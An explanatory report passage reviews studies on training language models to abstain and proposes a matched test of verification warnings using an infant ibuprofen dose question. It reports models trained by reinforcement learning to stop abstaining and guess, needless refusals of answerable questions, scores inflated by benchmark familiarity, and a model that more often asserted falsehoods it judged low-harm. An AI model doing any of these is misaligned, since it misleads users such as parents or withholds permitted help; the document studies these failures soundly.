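Finally, a test can keep the question the same and change the conversation around it. The chatbot may lose its search tool, or the user may want the ibuprofen dose for a real baby instead of a quiz. A model that decides whether to warn based only on the topic can do well on a new dataset, and even on a new subject if it sounds serious, but it cannot adjust its warnings when the tools or stakes change. Tests of these changes reveal the most about verification warnings, but most training studies leave them out.

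In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Amita Kamath, Robin Jia and Percy Liang trained a model to answer questions about passages in the SQuAD collection, then tested it on a mixture of SQuAD and five other collections. The model's own probabilities were a poor guide to when it should abstain because it was overconfident on unfamiliar questions. So they trained a separate classifier to predict the model's errors, using examples that included unfamiliar data from a different source than the test questions. Training on one kind of unfamiliar question helped moderately with others. With 80% accuracy on the questions it answered, the model could answer 56% of the test questions, compared with 48% when it relied on its probabilities.

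### Training on questions about time

Later studies trained the language model itself to abstain. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used TimeQA, a collection of more than 20,000 questions whose answers depend on a date. Each question comes with a long document, and some questions have no answer. For example, the correct reply to a question about the actress Anna Karina's spouse from 1966 to 1967 is "No Answer" because she had no husband then, but GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre.

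Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on the correct replies. They also trained the smaller one with reinforcement learning, after briefly fine-tuning it on reasoning written by OpenAI's o1. They then tested the models on three benchmarks that don't require reasoning about dates: HellaSwag, in which a model chooses how a text continues; SQuAD, which has questions about a passage that may not contain the answer; and the MMLU exam.

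The table shows the results of training on the easier half of TimeQA. The first number in each cell is how many times the model correctly abstained, and the second is how many times it abstained on a question that had an answer. HellaSwag and MMLU each had about 240 unanswerable questions, and SQuAD had 1,531.

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 36 / 267 | 18 / 103 | 1,266 / 1,047 |
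| 1.5B, fine-tuning | 43 / 161 | 28 / 133 | 1,052 / 665 |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 5 / 1 | 8 / 1 | 11 / 4 |
| 7B, before training | 7 / 44 | 17 / 60 | 193 / 19 |
| 7B, fine-tuning | 33 / 134 | 42 / 92 | 1,062 / 330 |

The benefits of fine-tuning carried over partly to unseen domains. The 7B model's rate of correct abstention on SQuAD rose from 13% to 69%. SQuAD resembles TimeQA, since both require a model to recognize when a document does not answer the question. On HellaSwag, the same model made 26 more correct abstentions but also 90 more needless ones. Fine-tuning had taught it something useful about documents, but on this less similar task it mostly made the model abstain more often.

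On SQuAD, the 1.5B model abstained correctly 214 fewer times after fine-tuning, although Zhou and colleagues describe the gains in correct abstention as consistent for both models. The 1.5B model also made 382 fewer needless abstentions, so it became less cautious and slightly more selective. Fine-tuning on the harder half of TimeQA, which has vaguer dates such as "early 1980s", carried over less well. The 1.5B model then abstained correctly less often on all three collections than before any fine-tuning.

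After reinforcement learning, the model almost stopped abstaining, and its rate of correct abstention on SQuAD fell from 83% to under 1%. On the easier half of TimeQA, however, reinforcement learning had produced more correct abstentions than fine-tuning and raised the share of exactly correct replies to 43.4%, above GPT-4o's 40.0%. A developer who saw only these results on familiar questions would have had no warning of the failure elsewhere.

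The reward may explain part of this overconfidence. An exactly right answer earned 2 points, a correct "No Answer" earned 1, and a wrong answer or a needless abstention earned nothing, apart from partial credit for overlapping words and a bonus for format. Only 12.4% of the questions in the easier half had no answer. If a model cannot tell which ones, abstaining earns it 0.124 points on average, while answering earns 2x, where x is its chance of being exactly right. Answering therefore earns more on average when x is above 6.2%.

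When Zhou and colleagues raised the share of unanswerable questions to 50%, this break-even point rose to 25%, and the model ended up abstaining on every question. A model can respond to such a reward by learning how common unanswerable questions are in its training data, without learning to recognize one. What it has learned then does not help in a domain where the proportion is different.

The ability to answer correctly carried over better than the ability to abstain. In a comparison with a simpler reward, the model trained on the easier half answered 29.8% of the harder questions exactly right, slightly more than the 26.7% for the model trained on the harder half. Better accuracy on new questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has also learned when to abstain.

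### Training on mathematics

*Abstain-R1* reports a much more encouraging result for reinforcement learning. It trained Qwen2.5-3B on SUM, which pairs solvable math problems with unsolvable versions, such as one that asks for x² + y without defining y. On a solvable problem, a correct answer earned 1 point and "I don't know" lost 1. On an unsolvable problem, "I don't know" earned 0.3, and the model got another 0.7 if it correctly explained what was missing. Rewarding that explanation makes the method unusually relevant to verification warnings, which must tell the reader what to check.

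The test covers eight domains: mathematics, biology, medicine, ethics, social bias, fact-checking, reading comprehension and world knowledge. None of them was new to the finished model, which had been fine-tuned on 4,600 examples from the same eight domains before reinforcement learning. Apart from some additional math problems, the test questions come from the same datasets as those examples. The finished model's scores therefore cannot show that abstention learned on mathematics carries over to medicine.

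Better evidence comes from a version that skipped the fine-tuning, so that its only training in abstention was on mathematics.

| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | Declined unanswerable questions | Declined answerable questions | Declined and explained what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 18.8% | 0.6% |
| Five examples in the prompt, no training | 59.2% | 23.2% | 44.4% |
| Fine-tuning on eight domains | 51.9% | 17.3% | 37.0% |
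| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 65.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Both kinds of training | 68.1% | 20.4% | 55.1% |

The version trained only on mathematics declined 65.1% of the unanswerable questions and declined fewer answerable ones than any other version. Mathematics makes up about a third of the unanswerable questions, judging from how the results for each domain combine into the total. Even if this version declined all of those, it must also have declined nearly half of the unanswerable questions in other domains, compared with about 11% before training, so the training transferred to new subjects.

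However, the improvement over the untrained model overstates what training taught. The untrained model is a poor baseline because it declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. Adding five examples to the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised its rate of correct refusals from 9.4% to 59.2%. The model evidently had much of the ability already and needed only to learn when and how to express it. Compared with the five examples, reinforcement learning on mathematics mainly reduced needless refusals.

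Explanations did not carry over in the same way. With an explanation, a parent would be told "I don't know the strength of your liquid" instead of just "I don't know". Without the fine-tuning, the model correctly explained the problem in 8.5% of unanswerable cases. During training, it earned the extra 0.7 points only if a small, strict language model accepted the explanation. In a sample of 174 explanations, this judge rejected 94 that a stronger model, o4-mini, accepted. A model that rarely produces an acceptable explanation gets little reward to learn from.

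The finished model's selectivity also varied by domain. In mathematics, it declined 68.6% of unanswerable questions and only 0.4% of answerable ones. In medicine, the figures were 53% and 11%. In fact-checking, it declined 73% of unanswerable questions but also half of the answerable ones. An average across domains would hide how much less selective the model was in fact-checking than in mathematics.

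Two further benchmarks played no part in training. On SelfAware, correct refusals rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, but *Abstain-R1* does not report needless refusals there. The other, Abstain-QA, has three parts:

| Part of Abstain-QA | Declined unanswerable questions, before → after | Declined answerable questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Carnatic music | 39.7% → 45.5% | 35.4% → 38.9% |
| MMLU exam questions | 15.0% → 14.6% | 4.6% → 2.6% |
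| PopQA | 35.8% → 60.6% | 8.6% → 12.0% |

The model improved substantially on PopQA, a new dataset, but the fine-tuning had already covered its subject, general knowledge. The clearest case of a new subject is Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India, where the model still declined answerable questions almost as often as unanswerable ones. *Abstain-R1* takes the small rise in correct refusals on Carnatic music as a sign that abstention transfers beyond the trained domains, but this evidence is weak because needless refusals rose more than half as much.

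It is unclear why reinforcement learning made one small Qwen model stop abstaining on new subjects and taught another to abstain on them. The rewards alone don't explain it, because in both studies a model that could not tell answerable from unanswerable questions would usually have earned more by answering. In *Abstain-R1*, declining every question would have lost at least 0.4 points on average, because 70% of the training questions were answerable. The paired problems may have mattered more. When two problems are nearly identical and only one is solvable, the topic gives no clue, so a model has to find the missing condition. The studies also differ in model size, share of unanswerable questions and prompts, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

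### Broad benchmarks

Developers can also test any finished model on a benchmark that spans many subjects, without setting up a training experiment. *AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets with different reasons to abstain, including unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Its best-known result, from 2025, is that reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. Ravikumar notes that this average comes from only two pairs of models, but that abstention fell even in domains the reasoning models were explicitly trained on.

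Switching on reasoning also lowered correct refusals in all four newer models that Lei and colleagues compared on questions from *AbstentionBench*. Some current models do well on these questions without much reasoning. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, declined 91.9% of them.

A public benchmark does not stay unseen for long. The fine-tuning data for *Abstain-R1* came from *AbstentionBench*, and K2's developers took the prompt for their abstention data from AA-Omniscience. After such training, a high score on the source benchmark may reflect familiarity with it.

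AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of factual questions in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. A correct answer adds one point, an error subtracts one and abstaining scores zero. According to Ravikumar, only three of the 36 models in the original 2025 comparison scored above zero. Scores have since improved for some models. On a scale from −100 to 100, the 2026 results in *K2-Horizon* correspond to about +16 for Claude Sonnet 5, +4 for the largest K2 model and −10 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

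AA-Omniscience penalizes every error equally, whether it concerns a drug dose or a programming library, and models answer its questions without tools. It can therefore show whether a model recognizes the limits of its memory across many subjects, but not whether the model would behave differently with a search engine or when a patient is waiting for the answer.

Aashiq Muhamed and colleagues designed *RefusalBench* in 2025 because models can memorize fixed test questions or exploit quirks in how researchers wrote them. Their software generates new items from existing questions and documents, using 176 ways of introducing a flaw, such as a contradiction or a missing fact, at three levels of intensity. Even that year's frontier models got less than half of the refusal decisions right when a question came with several documents. Detecting a flaw and identifying its type also turned out to be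 separate skills, as the results of training on mathematics alone would suggest. New items make memorization less useful, but a model could still learn patterns in the software's output, so a strong result needs confirmation on questions from another source.

Developers' tests show that caution can decline from one release to the next. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that on closed-book factual questions, which a model must answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. On AA-Omniscience, it declined only 2% of the questions. Its net score was slightly lower than that of Mythos 5, so if the score subtracts errors from correct answers, slightly fewer than half of the additional answers were right. At that accuracy, the additional answers would do a quiz player almost no harm, but someone asking about a dose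 would be better off if the model abstained.

The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 more often went along with instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the falsehood to be low-harm. This behavior is undesirable, but it suggests that potential harm affects how strictly the model keeps to the truth. Closed-book tests don't show whether potential harm also affects how readily the model admits that it hasn't checked something.

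Closed-book questions also leave out uncertainty about matters that have no answer key, such as whether a research idea is new. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's assessment of the successor model, Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In research exercises, the model was highly capable of supporting literature review but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and to the importance of technical details. Scientists need warnings about uncertain novelty as much as about uncertain melting points, and a model may give reliable warnings about only one of them.

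### A test with matched questions

A test should keep the topic fixed and vary the tools and the stakes separately, to distinguish a general sense of which claims need checking the model cannot do from a reaction to certain topics. For example, four versions of the ibuprofen question could all ask how many milliliters to give a five-month-old who weighs 7 kg, and state the country and the strength of the liquid. In two versions, a parent is about to give the medicine. In the other two, the user is writing a practice quiz that nobody will use to treat a child. One version in each pair includes the current NHS page.

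The table shows when a model would warn if it had a general sense and if it relied on each of three simpler cues.

| Version | General sense | Topic | Stakes only | Missing source only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, no source | Warning | Warning | Warning | Warning |
| Parent, NHS page included | None | Warning | Warning | None |
| Quiz, no source | None | Warning | None | Warning |
| Quiz, NHS page included | None | Warning | None | None |

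All four models behave correctly in the first version, which is the only one that most tests of medical warnings would include. The other three reveal the difference. If w₁ to w₄ are the shares of questions with a warning in the four versions, in the order of the table, a simple measure of a general sense is

I = (w₁ − w₂) − (w₃ − w₄).

I measures how much more a missing source matters when the stakes are high. If the model has a general sense of which claims need checking it cannot do, I is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. If it relies only on the topic cue, I is (1 − 1) − (1 − 1) = 0. I is also 0 if it relies only on the stakes cue or only on the missing-source cue.

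The score should count both missed warnings, where a reply to the first version lacks one, and needless warnings, where a reply to any of the other three includes one. A model that relies on the topic cue never misses a warning but adds a needless one in all three of the other versions. Relying on the stakes cue or the missing-source cue adds a needless warning in one of the three each. A model that never warns would be right in three of the four versions, so its plain accuracy would be 75%, even though it fails in the only version where the baby is at risk.

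A stricter score, like that of *AgentAbstain*, would give credit only when a model handles all four versions of a question correctly. A model that warns at random with probability q succeeds with probability q(1 − q)³, which reaches a maximum of about 10.5% at q = 0.25. A model that relies on any one of the simpler cues in the table scores zero.

The correct label for each version depends on the model's reliability. With the values from the four-action example, a model with a 90% chance of being right should warn the parent but not the quiz writer. Giving the model the NHS page removes the need to warn the parent only if it raises that chance above 98.4%. Models can misapply a guideline even when they have the text, so the testers would have to measure each model's accuracy in each version. They should also include claims that need no warning in any version because the model almost never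 gets them wrong, such as that ibuprofen lowers fever.

The subjects used for testing must be absent from training. Developers could train on medicine and law, for example, then test on electrical work, car repair and tax. A question about the cable for an electric shower can be varied in the same way as the one about ibuprofen. The user is either about to install the cable or preparing a practice exam, and the conversation either includes the manufacturer's instructions or doesn't. A second round could hold out a type of tool, so that a model trained on conversations with and without search is tested on conversations where a file is missing.

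Several details could spoil such a test:

- The stakes should appear as facts, such as the baby's age, since the word "dangerous" could itself trigger a warning. Xiao's small experiment suggests that some agents react to explicit warnings of risk more than to the risk itself.
- Versions without a source should include an unrelated document of similar length. Zhou and colleagues found that a model abstained less as they added more retrieved facts to its prompt, so the amount of text could have an effect of its own.
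- The answers should come from dated official documents. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of MMLU questions, and in 57% of those on virology, which would be enough to mislabel many claims.
- A warning should count only if it refers to the right claim. "Consult a professional" at the end of a reply about cable sizes doesn't tell the reader what to look up.

The test would also need to be fairly large. With 100 independent questions in each version and warning rates near 50%, the standard error of I is about 0.10, so a true value of 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from zero. With 400 per version, the standard error falls to 0.05.

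### Which parts existing studies cover

Existing studies have tried most of these elements separately. In the table, "tested after training" means that researchers trained a model to abstain and then tested it on subjects that the training did not cover.

| Study | Tested after training on new subjects | Same topic in matched versions | Access to evidence or tools varies | Stakes vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
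| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Abstain-R1* | Partly | In mathematics | No | No |
| *RefusalBench* | No | Yes | Quality of the documents | No |
| EchoSpec | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| *AgentAbstain* | No | Yes | Yes | Not in matched versions |
| UtilityBench | No | No | No | Yes, but along with the question |

EchoSpec comes closest to a matched test of access to evidence after training, but Yang and colleagues did not test other subjects or vary the stakes. The tasks in *AgentAbstain* range from harmless reports to irreversible actions, but the harmless and harmful tasks are not versions of the same task. In UtilityBench, the stakes change only when the question changes, so a model could score well by recognizing which subjects are usually dangerous.

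None of these studies combines all four elements, and none scores a verification warning separately from an abstention. Extending *AgentAbstain* would be the most direct way to fill this gap. Each pair of tasks in its missing-tool category already has one version with the necessary tool and one without, so researchers could write a low-stakes and a high-stakes form of both. They would also have to let an agent pass by completing a report and marking what it could not check, which fails under the current rules.
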